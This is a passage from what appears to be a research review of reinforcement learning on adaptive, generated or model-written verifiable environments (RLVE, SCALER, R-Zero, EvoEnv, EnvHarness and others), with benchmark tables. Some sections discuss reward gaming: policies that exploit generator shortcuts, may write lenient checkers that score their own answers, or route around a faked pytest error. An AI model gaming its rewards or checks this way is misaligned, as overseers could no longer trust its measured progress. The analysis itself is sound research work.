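The best-known result for RLVE comes from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 hours of H100 GPU time on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, logic, science and instruction following. Zeng and colleagues trained it further on all 400 RLVE environments, which raised its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours. Continuing the original training raised the score by only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours.

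Another comparison started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a model trained on example solutions but not yet trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. After the same number of steps, training with RLVE gave an average score about two points higher than training on the DeepMath-103K mathematics problems. RLVE scored higher on programming, logic and most of the mathematics tests, and about the same on AIME.

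Neither run isolates the effect of adaptive difficulty, because the problems differ too.

| Comparison | Same environments in both runs? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive or fixed levels, one task | Yes | Adaptive equal or better |
| Adaptive or fixed levels, 256 environments | Yes | Adaptive better for all four models |
| RLVE or more of ProRL's original data | No | +3.37 or +0.49 points |
| RLVE or DeepMath-103K | No | RLVE about two points higher |

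A model that has learned all it can from one dataset might improve on any sufficiently new one. To separate this effect from that of adaptive difficulty, Zeng and colleagues would have needed to train ProRL-1.5B-v2 on the 400 environments at fixed difficulty and test it on the same six benchmarks. Their closest experiment used 256 environments and included this model, but tested it on held-out puzzles. The variety of RLVE's tasks may also explain its lead on programming and logic, since DeepMath-103K contains only mathematics. In a separate experiment, adding environments improved results on held-out ones.

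### Converting contest problems automatically

Building 400 environments by hand takes a lot of expert work. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) automates much of it by starting from programming contest problems. These already have descriptions and correct programs, so they lack only a generator that produces inputs of a chosen size.

A language model reads each problem and identifies the quantities that control its size, such as the length of a list or the number of connections in a network. It then writes a generator that produces inputs of a given size. Several independently written solutions must agree on the generated inputs. The answers must also vary when the generator runs repeatedly at one size, since otherwise the policy could learn a single answer. A search then finds the largest inputs that fit in the prompt and that the solutions can process in time. Xu and colleagues obtained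 2,739 environments from 4,973 suitable problems. Only the difficulty of these environments changes during training.

SCALER adjusts difficulty in both directions. If d is an environment's current difficulty and acc is the policy's accuracy on its latest problems, the next difficulty is

d + β(acc − τ)

where τ is the target accuracy and β controls the size of the adjustment. The result cannot fall below 0 or exceed the environment's maximum. Suppose τ is 0.5, β is 1 and d is 2. If six of eight attempts are right, d rises to 2.25. If only two of the next eight are right, it falls back to 2. SCALER can therefore respond after eight attempts, while RLVE waits for 128, but eight attempts give a much noisier estimate of accuracy.

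SCALER also trains on only 64 environments at a time. It replaces an environment when its difficulty has stopped rising over ten steps, or when the policy has spent five steps either failing every attempt or working at the highest level. The replaced environment returns to the pool and may be chosen again. Replacing environments addresses a limit of any difficulty setting. As Xu and colleagues point out, longer lists and larger networks still come from the same template, so a policy can master the pattern and stop learning.

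Their comparison gives average scores on five benchmarks:

| Training problems | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 35.9% |
| DeepMath-103K | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| MATH, 7,500 problems | 38.9% | 52.0% |
| RLVE | 37.8% | 53.5% |
| SCALER | 40.2% | 54.3% |

RLVE beat both fixed datasets on the larger model but did worse than both on the smaller one, so adaptive difficulty does not guarantee an advantage. SCALER scored highest on both models, and two further runs on the smaller model gave similar scores. However, its 1,300 training steps on the larger model took about 960 GPU hours, roughly twice as many as training on either fixed dataset. Late in training, the policy's responses had grown to about 5,400 tokens, compared with about 1,900 on MATH and 2,300 on DeepMath-103K. The table therefore does not show that training near the policy's limit improves the model more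 for the same compute. Such training may still raise the final score, since progress on the fixed datasets levelled off earlier.

Xu and colleagues also chose difficulty levels at random instead of by rule, and accuracy fell. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of adaptivity, but the random version also drew five problems from each environment instead of one, which changed the mix of tasks in each batch.

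#### When longer inputs do not make a harder problem

Two of the three generators printed in *SCALER* show how a difficulty setting can fail. In one problem, a song is a list of whole numbers, and the solver may raise any of them by 1 to make as many different numbers as possible. The printed generator draws numbers that are already all different, so the answer is always the length of the list (3 for the list 3, 7, 5), and a longer list needs no more reasoning. The generator also draws only from 1 to 9, so it crashes if the difficulty setting requires more than nine numbers, though the listed levels go up to 418.

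In the other problem, the solver may reverse the signs of numbers at the start and end of a list to make its sum as large as possible. The printed generator produces only positive numbers, so the best choice is to reverse none of them, and the solver only has to add up the list.

The checker would score both tasks correctly, but a policy that learned the shortcut would pass level after level, and the rising difficulty would look like progress in reasoning. The check for varied answers should have caught the song generator, so the printed code may differ from what Xu and colleagues ran. That check would not have caught the addition exercise, because different lists have different sums. A better check would test whether a simple rule, such as adding up the list, always gives the right answer.

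### How much the thresholds matter

RLVE raises difficulty at 90% accuracy and Stojanovski and colleagues' experiment does so at 70%, but neither threshold comes from a theory of how models learn. Designers could defend their thresholds by showing that other values work equally well. Xu and colleagues tested some of SCALER's settings this way and concluded that the method is not very sensitive to them.

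Some of SCALER's advantage seems to depend on choosing well how long to wait before retiring an environment as impossible or fully mastered. On the smaller model, its average score was 40.2% with a wait of five steps, 38.9% with one step and 38.1% with ten. DeepMath-103K scored 39.1%, so waiting one or ten steps would have erased SCALER's lead. Three runs with the default setting varied much less, between 39.7% and 40.5%. A fair comparison with a fixed dataset would therefore require equal effort tuning both.

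### Whether one number can describe difficulty

Longer lists make sorting harder in one obvious way. A customer's request can be hard in many ways at once. *Ecom-RLVE*, a project that began at a PyTorch hackathon, extends RLVE to shopping assistants that search a catalogue, ask questions and fill a basket. A program checks the final basket against a hidden order, and another language model plays the customer. A single difficulty number controls 12 aspects of the task, including these four:

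| Aspect | Level 0 | Level 6 | Level 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements the customer has | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that the customer leaves one out | 5% | 70% | about 80% |
| Irrelevant search results | 0% | 12% | 24% |
| Items that sell out during the conversation | 0% | 30% | 50% |

Changing every difficulty setting together is simple, but it makes it hard to tell why a model fails. At level 8, a model had to order three products from a message full of typing errors. It found all three, but chose the wrong filter for an air fryer and the wrong size for some tank tops, and never fully corrected either mistake. It needed practice at choosing product options and correcting its mistakes. A lower level would have given it fewer options, but also fewer typing errors and missing details, which did not cause the failure.

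There is little evidence so far that this version works. *Ecom-RLVE* trained Qwen 3 8B for 300 steps on the basket task alone and reports that the difficulty the model reached kept rising. This shows that the model improved at the task, but without a run at fixed difficulty, it does not show that adapting the difficulty helped.

Robotics had an earlier form of this idea. In 2019, OpenAI used automatic domain randomization to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The hand learned in simulation, where physical properties such as friction and the size of the cube each had a range. The training program tested the policy at the edge of a range, widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. OpenAI wanted the policy to handle enough simulated conditions that it would also work in the real world.

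An environment for language models could keep a separate level for each aspect of a task. It would need enough attempts to measure the policy on each one, and it could miss difficulties that appear only when several aspects combine. Some tasks may also have no obvious quantity to adjust. A larger picture, for example, is not necessarily harder to interpret. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) notes that tasks combining text and images are often graded by size, although much of their difficulty comes from particular abilities that the model lacks.

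### Order within a range

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) directly challenge training from easy to hard in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*. They generated arithmetic word problems, and logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. For one kind of word problem, they trained models on solutions of one to five steps, either in random order or from easy to hard, with the same number of updates. The table shows accuracy on problems that needed at least 11 steps.

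| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |

Training helped every model, but the order of difficulty made almost no difference. The same was true of the other tasks and of schedules that went from hard to easy. In contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that its easy-to-hard schedule improved results, especially on hard tasks and on tasks outside the training range. The paper attributes the improvement to the frequent rewards that easy problems give the policy early on. It also finds that the schedule has to move on from easy problems quickly, because too much practice on them hinders learning on hard tasks.

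The starting difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. Before training, Llama-3.2-1B solved 39% to 95% of the word problems at each level used in training. Random order therefore gave it plenty of groups with both correct and incorrect attempts, which left little for a schedule to improve. Easy problems should help more when the policy fails nearly every attempt at the hard ones.

Mordig and colleagues also kept both orders within the same five levels. Qwen3-1.7B started with at least 97% accuracy on all of them, so neither order could provide the harder problems it needed. RLVE would have moved on to six steps and beyond. Their results are strong evidence against relying on order alone, but they do not test the main advantage of an adaptive generator, going beyond any range chosen in advance.

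### Larger models

The experiments comparing adaptive with fixed difficulty on hand-built environments use models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current ones. Larger models may learn the methods for solving the puzzles sooner, so the higher levels would test little more than accuracy over long answers. Shi and colleagues later found that training on hand-built environments lowered the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

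Rising difficulty can help larger models in at least some settings. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports gains for models with 27 and 35 billion parameters on command-line tasks that became harder with each generation. But the harder tasks came from newly synthesized environments, so the gains do not show that raising a difficulty setting in a hand-built environment would have been enough.

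## Environments written or altered by a model during training

Raising a difficulty setting doesn't change the checker's code. A model that writes or alters environments during training can produce much more varied tasks, but it can also produce wrong rewards. This makes it harder to satisfy the fourth premise, that the reward stays correct while the environment changes. Researchers were generating environments alongside agents before language models could write useful code. In 2019, Wang and colleagues introduced Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), which randomly altered obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers, kept new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard, and trained a walker on each. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* notes that POET also moved agents between environments, so that skills learned in one could help with another.

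PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains the generator as well. The generator designs mazes, and two agents, the learner and a second agent, try to solve each one. The generator's reward is the learner's regret, which is how far the learner falls short of the best possible score. The best possible score is unknown, so PAIRED uses the second agent's score instead. If the second agent scores 0.9 and the learner 0.3, the generator earns 0.6. It earns nothing for an impossible maze, because both agents score 0, or for one that both solve equally well. A generator rewarded only for the learner's failures would learn to build impossible mazes.

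In POET and PAIRED, the simulator records how far a walker gets or whether an agent reaches the goal, so the environment generator cannot make the reward wrong. When a language model generates the tasks, it can write the question, the answer and the checker. The reliability of the reward then depends on who writes the task, what determines the right answer, and what the writer is rewarded for.

### Rewards for writing tasks

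*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2025) trained one model both to write small Python tasks and to solve them. For example, the model might write a function that removes the vowels from a word and reverses the remaining letters, along with the input "planet". Python runs the function and returns "tnlp". One kind of task is to predict this output from the function and the input. Another is to find an input that makes the function return "tnlp", so "plant" would also be correct. A third kind asks for the function itself. In the first two kinds, the prompt contains the function, so the solver doesn't have to rely on a description in words that might not match the checker.

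Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model. The Challenger writes mathematics questions in words, and the Solver answers each one ten times. R-Zero has no program that can work out the answer, so it treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the Challenger earns

1 − 2|p − 1/2|

minus a penalty if the question resembles many others in the batch.

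EvoEnv, the system that Shi and colleagues built, has the policy write complete environments, including the program that generates problems, the wording of the prompt and the checker. The part of the writer's reward that depends on difficulty is highest at a pass rate of 0.3:

exp(−(p − 0.3)² / 2s²)

Here p is the pass rate and s sets how quickly the reward falls as p moves away from 0.3. In Absolute Zero, the writer's reward is 1 − p, or 0 if the policy always or never solves the task.

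| | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | EvoEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the task | The policy | A second copy of the model | The policy |
| Source of the right answer | Running the program | The Solver's majority vote | Code that the policy wrote |
| Writer's reward if p is 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | Middle |
| Writer's reward if p is 3/8 | 0.625 | 0.75 | Highest |
| Writer's reward if p is 7/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | Lowest |

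EvoEnv's exact values depend on s, but their order does not.

In practice, Absolute Zero's target pass rate is close to EvoEnv's, although it seems to favour tasks that the policy almost never solves. The writer gets no reward when every attempt at a task fails, which happens often on such tasks when there are only a few attempts. For eight attempts and a true pass rate of p, the writer's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸. This peaks at 0.65 when the pass rate is about 26%, and is 0.29 at a pass rate of 5%.

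R-Zero differs more, because its p measures how often the Solver's answers agree, not how often they are correct. The question "How many months have 28 days?" might split the Solver's answers evenly between 1 and 12. The Challenger would then earn the full reward, even though the question is ambiguous rather than difficult.

Absolute Zero used no human-written tasks, yet its models scored 1.8 points higher on average than earlier models trained by reinforcement learning on human-written problems in mathematics or code. Training improved its coding models more as they got larger, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Running the code guarantees only that the answers are right, and Zhao and colleagues report that a version based on Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning.

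### Labels decided by majority vote

Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on mathematics benchmarks by 6.49 points. In tests by Huang and colleagues, R-Zero also beat Absolute Zero on mathematics, by 3.5 points on that model and by 1.0 point on the 8-billion-parameter version. R-Zero trained on mathematics while Absolute Zero trained on code, so this comparison does not show that votes make good labels.

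The labels became less accurate as the questions became harder. Huang and colleagues measured this by comparing the labels for 200 questions from each of the first three rounds with GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct.

| Round | Majority labels that were correct | Qwen3-4B-Base's average score after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 69% | 48.4% |
| 3 | 63% | 49.1% |
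| 4 | – | 46.5% |

Smaller models peaked sooner, those with 1.7 billion parameters after two rounds and those with 0.6 billion after one. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar decline for VisPlay, which trains a model to write questions about images. The estimated accuracy of VisPlay's labels fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

The Challenger's reward makes this decline likely because it is highest when the Solver's answers split evenly, and a vote is unreliable when the answers disagree. R-Zero limits the damage by keeping only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, since very low agreement often means that a question is badly posed. It is less certain that bad labels caused the drop in round 4. Repeating the training on the same questions with reliable answers could test this.

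R-Zero has also done badly on models that were stronger to begin with. Shi and colleagues ran it on three of them, and the models' average scores fell by 0.6 to 2.0 points.

#### How the collapse happens

Votes can also fail when the questions stay the same. Gupta and Joshi review studies that train on fixed collections of questions with majority answers as labels. In one study, only 37% of the labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. A reward can be correct even when the label is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12, and eight rollouts give 12 once, 5 twice, and five other numbers once each. The label is therefore 5, so the two rollouts that answered 5 are wrongly rewarded and the one that answered 12 wrongly gets 0. The other five rollouts are wrong and correctly get 0, so five of the eight rewards are correct.

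Training then makes the answer 5 more common. Once six of the eight rollouts produce 5, one produces 12 and one produces another number, only one of the eight rewards is correct, although the average reward has risen from 0.25 to 0.75.

Real training runs follow this pattern. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. In another, the policy's accuracy on its rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. One study tested several rewards that come from the policy itself, and all of them led to collapse within roughly 1,000 steps on datasets large enough for ordinary training.

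Training on votes can help on small sets of questions, as when it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME. That model's gains on older tests are suspect, though, because it may have seen the problems before. Across three models in another study, 21.6% of problems were no longer solved after training on votes and only 0.7% were newly solved, even though the success rate of single attempts held steady or rose. This can happen when a policy becomes more consistent on problems it usually solves and stops solving the rest.

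Modest outside checking prevents much of the damage. In one study that required a Lean proof of the majority answer, three models averaged about the same as with true labels (35.40 and 35.56 in one comparison). In another, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random. Methods that stabilize training without outside information only delay the collapse.

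### How EvoEnv checks the environments it writes

In EvoEnv, the policy writes code that determines the right answer, so no vote is needed. This relies on the solve–verify asymmetry. Absolute Zero also uses code, but each of its programs yields a single problem. An EvoEnv environment can produce any number of problems, so careful checking takes less work per problem, but a mistake in the environment affects more problems.

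Training starts from ten seed environments, which include sorting, finding the bridges in a network, and packing a knapsack. At each step, the policy sees some existing environments as examples and writes 128 new candidates. A program then puts each candidate through five layers of tests:

1. The code is valid Python and has the expected parts.
2. It runs with several random seeds and difficulty settings.
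3. The same seed always gives the same problem, prompt and answer.
4. Different seeds and difficulty settings give different problems.
5. The checker accepts the reference answer and rejects altered, malformed and wrongly typed ones, and the code that reads the response does not leak the reference answer.

The writer loses 1 point for a candidate that fails layer 1, half a point for one that passes only layer 1, and a quarter of a point for one that passes only the first two layers. Only a candidate that passes all five layers can earn the reward for difficulty, which is at most 1.

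These tests cannot show whether the code matches the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for the most valuable set of items that weighs no more than 10. One item has weight 6 and value 9, and two others each have weight 5 and value 7. The best choice is the two lighter items, worth 14. If the code always takes the item with the most value per unit of weight, it will start with the heavier one, have no room for another and return 9. This code could pass all five layers and reward the wrong answer.

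The policy therefore also reviews each passing candidate three times, with access to the source code, sample problems and the checker's verdicts. A single rejection excludes the candidate. Shi and colleagues compared the method with GPT-5.4's judgement on 79 environments. A single review caught 34% of those that GPT-5.4 considered faulty, and the three-review rule caught 88%. Three independent reviews that each catch 34% would together catch about 72%, so the higher figure may partly reflect luck in a small sample. GPT-5.4 considered four (9%) of the 44 environments that passed all three reviews faulty.

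#### Novelty and retirement

A writer that earned its reward for difficulty alone could keep producing variations of one successful template. EvoEnv discourages this by using a separate model, which does not change during training, to turn each prompt and program into a list of numbers and compare it with those of earlier environments. A candidate earns a bonus of

γ(1 − similarity)

where γ rises from 2 to 5 as the accepted environments become more alike. At a similarity of 0.7, the bonus is between 0.6 and 1.5, so novelty can matter more than difficulty. A candidate with a similarity of 0.8 or more cannot join the training pool.

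To join the pool, a candidate environment must also have up to eight trial problems on which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. EvoEnv retires an environment after five rounds of use and can then show it to the policy as an example for writing others. But it does not retire any of the ten original environments if that would bring the originals below a fifth of the pool. This rule is meant to keep the examples from drifting too far.

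In 100 steps, a run with Qwen3-4B-Instruct added 840 environments from at least 45 structurally different families, by Shi and colleagues' measure. However, 68% of the new environments involve number theory, which limits their variety. Some also seem to combine existing ideas, such as one from step 69 named SubsetCycleGCD_PrimeChain.

#### Whether lenient checkers pay

The policy writes the checkers that will later score its own answers, so it might learn to make them lenient. EvoEnv removes the most obvious incentive to do this, because a checker that accepts every answer gives a pass rate of 1, which earns little reward for difficulty and keeps the environment out of the pool.

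However, the writer can still be rewarded for an environment whose checker accepts some wrong answers. If the policy never solves a task, a correct checker gives a pass rate of zero, and the environment cannot join the pool. If the checker wrongly accepts three answers in ten, the writer earns the maximum reward for difficulty, because the false positives count as successes. Shi and colleagues suggest that the pass-rate test gives some protection against faulty environments that the review misses, but it stops only those that the policy always passes or always fails.

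Shi and colleagues keep the review's verdict out of the writer's reward so that the policy does not learn to write code that persuades the reviewer. However, a faulty environment that passes the five layers can receive as much reward as a sound one, so training does not discourage the faults that only a review can find.

The run with Qwen3-4B-Instruct shows no sign of widespread leniency. The policy's average score on its own environments fell from 0.88 to 0.61, while its accuracy on 50 unseen RLVE environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. If lenient checkers had spread, the training score would probably have risen without a matching gain elsewhere. But the run lasted only 100 steps, and the comparison with GPT-5.4 used environments from earlier runs. A better test would have an independent reviewer compare environments from the beginning and end of a much longer run.

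#### Results on stronger models

The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 72.4% | 71.0% |
| R-Zero | 47.8% | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| DAPO, on 17,000 fixed problems | 45.8% | 64.8% | 63.8% |
| RLVE | 50.3% | 69.2% | 69.5% |
| EvoEnv | 53.1% | 74.8% | 73.2% |

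EvoEnv was the only method that improved all three models. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which was already good at reasoning, got worse when trained on either the fixed problems or the hand-built RLVE environments.

The size of its improvement is uncertain because more than 60% of the total gain comes from three benchmarks on which Shi and colleagues ran each model only once. One of these, the science test GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions, so the five-point gain on it is about ten more correct answers.

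The comparison with RLVE may also be unfair. RLVE starts each environment at its easiest level and raises the difficulty slowly. If the comparison used all 400 environments and EvoEnv's batches of 64 problems, each environment supplied about 16 problems in 100 steps, enough for roughly one rise in difficulty. A strong model would then have spent the whole run on easy problems. That would be a disadvantage of RLVE in short runs, but weak evidence about whether a model writes better environments than people do.

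Shi and colleagues also removed parts of the writer's reward and repeated the training of Qwen3-4B-Thinking. On seven of the benchmarks, the model gained 2.4 points with the full method, 0.5 without the reward for valid environments of suitable difficulty, and 0.6 without the novelty bonus. They did not test the method without the review, so the review's effect on training is unknown.

### Self-play on bugs and conjectures

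A model can also create tasks by breaking something that works. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model puts bugs into real software projects and then tries to repair those that pass consistency checks. Because the model starts from working code, every bug has at least one known solution, the original version.

When researchers asked a model for bugs with a simple prompt, the bugs degenerated into superficial one-line changes, which give little practice in understanding a large program. Other ways of creating bugs made training more effective, though the differences were small.

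The same work tests whether the tasks need to keep changing. A second model, trained only to repair bugs that self-play had produced earlier, did worse than one that continued to create new bugs. The model that created new bugs may have done better because they matched its current ability, because it had more bugs to repair, or because creating them taught it how programs work. Replacing human tasks with synthetic ones does not explain the difference, since the bugs in both runs came from self-play.

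Mathematics allows a similar arrangement with a stronger checker. In STP, a theorem prover that Dong and Ma introduced in 2025, one model proposes conjectures in Lean and tries to prove them, and Lean checks each proof. The model learns to propose conjectures that it can prove only occasionally. AlphaProof's variations on contest problems work on the same principle. A conjecture first written in Lean cannot be a mistranslation of an informal question, so the reward is correct by construction. The conjecture may still be dull or useless, since Lean checks only the proof.

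### Changing the task but keeping the verifier

EnvHarness, from Huang and colleagues, changes existing environments from the outside. A layer of code between the policy and the environment alters the starting state, the available actions or what the policy observes, but leaves the original verifier in place. In the household task of putting a clean mug on the desk, the mug normally sits in the open. EnvHarness can change the task in three ways:

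| Component | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Put the mug in a drawer and close it before the policy starts | The policy has to search |
| Contract | Show only the first two sentences of each room's description | The policy has to build up a picture of the room over several steps |
| Chain | Add a second task, such as heating a potato | The policy has to keep going after the first success |

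In all three cases, the original verifier still checks whether a clean mug is on the desk. With a Chain, the second task's verifier must also report success.

A language model called EnvRigger chooses the changes. It examines five attempts by the policy, looks for a weakness, and writes a Stage or Contract that targets that weakness. After five new attempts, it accepts, revises or rejects the change. These attempts matter because a task can be unsolvable even when its verifier is correct. For example, if the task requires the policy to pick up a mug, a Contract that forbids this would make every attempt fail.

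Huang and colleagues' largest gain, 9.0 points on household tasks with unfamiliar arrangements, did not involve changing the policy's weights. They extracted written advice from its attempts and gave it that advice in later tasks. They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, which is a more relevant test of the reward:

| Test | Trained on original environments | Trained with EnvHarness |
|---|---|---|
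| Household tasks, familiar arrangements | 81.4% | 87.9% |
| Household tasks, unfamiliar arrangements | 89.6% | 88.8% |
| Online shopping, success rate | 66.0% | 67.4% |

The improvement on familiar arrangements is substantial, but the other two differences are small enough to be chance.

Keeping the verifier protects the reward, but the rest of the environment can still mislead the policy. In software tasks, some Contracts returned false messages, such as a claim that the testing program pytest was not installed. The rewards were still correct, but the policy learned to start pytest another way to get around a fault that EnvRigger had invented. The method can also run out of useful changes. By the third round, the policy solved about a third of the software training tasks on every attempt. EnvRigger tried to make these tasks harder, but its changes either had no effect or made success impossible.

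#### Simulators played by a language model

GenEnv uses a language model to simulate the environment. In a household task, for example, the policy writes that it opens a drawer, and the simulator describes what is inside. The simulator also generates new tasks near the policy's skill level, so the environment can adapt without anyone programming a new household.

According to Huang and colleagues, GenEnv's simulator also generates the policy's success signal. If the simulator loses track of the mug in the drawer, or treats an unverified claim that the mug is clean as true, there is no separate record of the house to correct it. In their comparison on household tasks, the policy succeeded 62.6% of the time with advice drawn from GenEnv, 62.4% with advice from the original environments and 68.3% with advice from EnvHarness. This test is somewhat indirect, since GenEnv is meant for training,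 not for extracting advice, but it gives no sign that the simulator's greater freedom made up for its lower reliability.

### Making tasks harder without studying the learner

All these systems use the policy's attempts to shape new tasks, but the task writer may not need training. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) leaves the writer's weights unchanged and selects among its tasks. The method relies on a known result. If a writer receives a reward R for each task and a penalty, with strength β, for drifting from its original task probabilities, the optimal writer multiplies each task's original probability by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 0.25, a task with a reward of 0.75 becomes about seven times as likely as a task with a reward of 0.25, if the two were originally equally likely.

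Deng and colleagues approximate this distribution by having the frozen model alter existing tasks, scoring the altered tasks with the solver, and favouring those with better scores. The method performed about as well as R-Zero in less than half the training time. This suggests that much of the benefit of co-evolution comes from choosing suitable tasks, which does not require training the model that writes them.

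In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, researchers at Tencent criticize co-evolution methods, which build new tasks from the current policy's failures in the current environments. They argue that such tasks tend to stay close to what the policy has already met, and run out as failures become rare. The methods they criticize include COvolve, a zero-sum game between policies and environments that language models write. The environment gains whatever the policy loses in such a game, so the game needs a separate rule against impossible tasks.

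The Tencent method makes tasks harder before training begins, without having the policy attempt them. Suppose a command-line task is to repair a web server. A group of language-model agents can make the task longer by adding a damaged database, change the scenario by using an unfamiliar server, or require a rarer skill, such as recovering lost settings from a compiled program. Each new version must pass three checks: a reference solution succeeds, doing nothing fails, and a review against a list of quality criteria finds no problem. The agents then alter the new version again, repeating the process for up to 15 generations.

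The environment adapts to the policy only through its schedule, and the process that writes its tasks is independent of the policy. The schedule starts with the earliest generation and moves on to the next environment when more than six of eight attempts succeed. In the first 50 training steps, this produced more groups with both successes and failures than a random order did.

#### Screening and results

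The Tencent researchers collected 47,678 public environments as starting points and kept 127, or about 0.3%. Each had to have a working reference solution, be of good quality, and be hard enough that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in at most four of eight attempts and needed at least 30 turns on average. Working environments could therefore be rejected for being too easy. The researchers then added newly generated environments that met the same standards, and selected 500 in total.

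Training raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, by 14.4 percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B and 18.0 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The table compares the best score each method reached.

| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Combining tasks that the policy failed | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| Co-evolution | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Environment evolution | 71.5% | 64.9% |

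Claude Opus 5 wrote the new tasks for all three methods, and each method used the same number of environments. The advantage over co-evolution is therefore hard to attribute to a better task-writing model or to more environments.

This comparison does not rule out a better version of co-evolution, however. The version tested wrote new tasks only every 50 training steps, so it responded slowly to the policy's progress. Each method's score is also its best from benchmark tests run every ten steps, which makes all the scores look somewhat better than a single final test would.

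The result is compatible with the finding that a model learns less from repairing old bugs than from continuing to create new ones. The old bugs were a fixed collection from earlier self-play, whereas Tencent prepared up to 15 generations of increasingly hard tasks. A policy needs harder tasks as it improves, but a writer can apparently prepare them in advance.

Rewards for very hard tasks are more difficult to check. With the larger changes that Tencent used by default, the pass rates of strong models such as Claude Opus 5 eventually fell to zero. Failed attempts alone cannot show whether such a task is extremely hard or its instructions omit something the tests require. The reference solution proves that the tests are passable, but its author may have known details that the policy does not. During development, people reviewed accepted environments and turned each fault they found into a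 new criterion, until they found no more. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* reports strong results but no error rate for the tests in the final environments, so it is unclear how often the rewards were correct.

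## Whether the learning carries over to other tasks

Even if every reward is correct and every problem has the right difficulty, a policy may improve only in the environments it trains in. The fifth premise is that what it learns carries over to other tasks. The evidence for this gets weaker as the test tasks become less like the training tasks.

The easiest test uses new instances from a training environment, such as lists the policy has never sorted. Memorizing lists helps little when the generator can always produce new ones, so a policy that passes has learned some kind of method. The method can also extend to larger problems, as Mordig and colleagues found when they trained models on short word problems and tested them on longer ones.

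A harder test uses held-out environments, which the training program never draws from, so a policy trained on sorting might face a route-finding puzzle. Mathematics and programming benchmarks are a harder test still, because other people wrote them for other purposes, though a program can still score the answers. The hardest test uses tasks that no program can check, such as choosing a research question. People have to judge the results, so these tests are slow and expensive.

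### One environment or 256

Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of their 400 environments and generated 50 problems from each for a fixed test of 2,500 problems. They built training collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments from the rest, with each collection containing all the smaller ones, and trained four models on each collection with identical settings. All four models were more accurate on the held-out environments when trained on larger collections.

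The single environment could generate as many problems as the run needed, so a shortage of problems can't explain why it did worst. A more likely reason is that one kind of problem rewards only a few habits. Sorting rewards copying numbers accurately and tracking which ones remain, but not backtracking after a wrong guess, which a route-finding puzzle often requires. More lists to sort would not change that. Zeng and colleagues point to the same pattern in game-playing agents and in supervised fine-tuning, where adding tasks matters more than adding data for the same tasks.

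However, the test environments come from the same suite as the training ones, and the same people wrote both. A collection of 256 environments is more likely than a collection of four to include one that closely resembles a given test puzzle. Zeng and colleagues could check this by looking separately at the held-out environments that resemble nothing in the training set. They also used only one sequence of collections, so the results for the smallest ones may depend on which environments they happened to include.

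On ordinary benchmarks, the number of environments seems to matter less. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 50 environments and on 300, in separate runs. Its average score rose from 49.2% to 50.2% with 50 environments and to 50.4% with 300. In Shi and colleagues' tests, training on RLVE's hand-built suite lowered the scores of two stronger models.

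### Producing environments in bulk

Researchers who want more varied environments need a less laborious way to build them than writing each one by hand. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models build them, but the models wrote ambiguous prompts, unreliable generators, and verifiers that broke on unexpected answers. The models were especially bad at designing problems that are easier to check than to solve. Many later projects therefore start from something that already works.

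SWE-smith (Yang et al., 2025) installs each working software project once, then breaks its code in many ways and keeps the changes that make at least one existing test fail. Building repository tasks from old bug fixes, by contrast, can require a new installation for every task. SWE-smith produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. Rajan's audit of SWE-smith rollouts showed that wrong repairs can still pass the tests.

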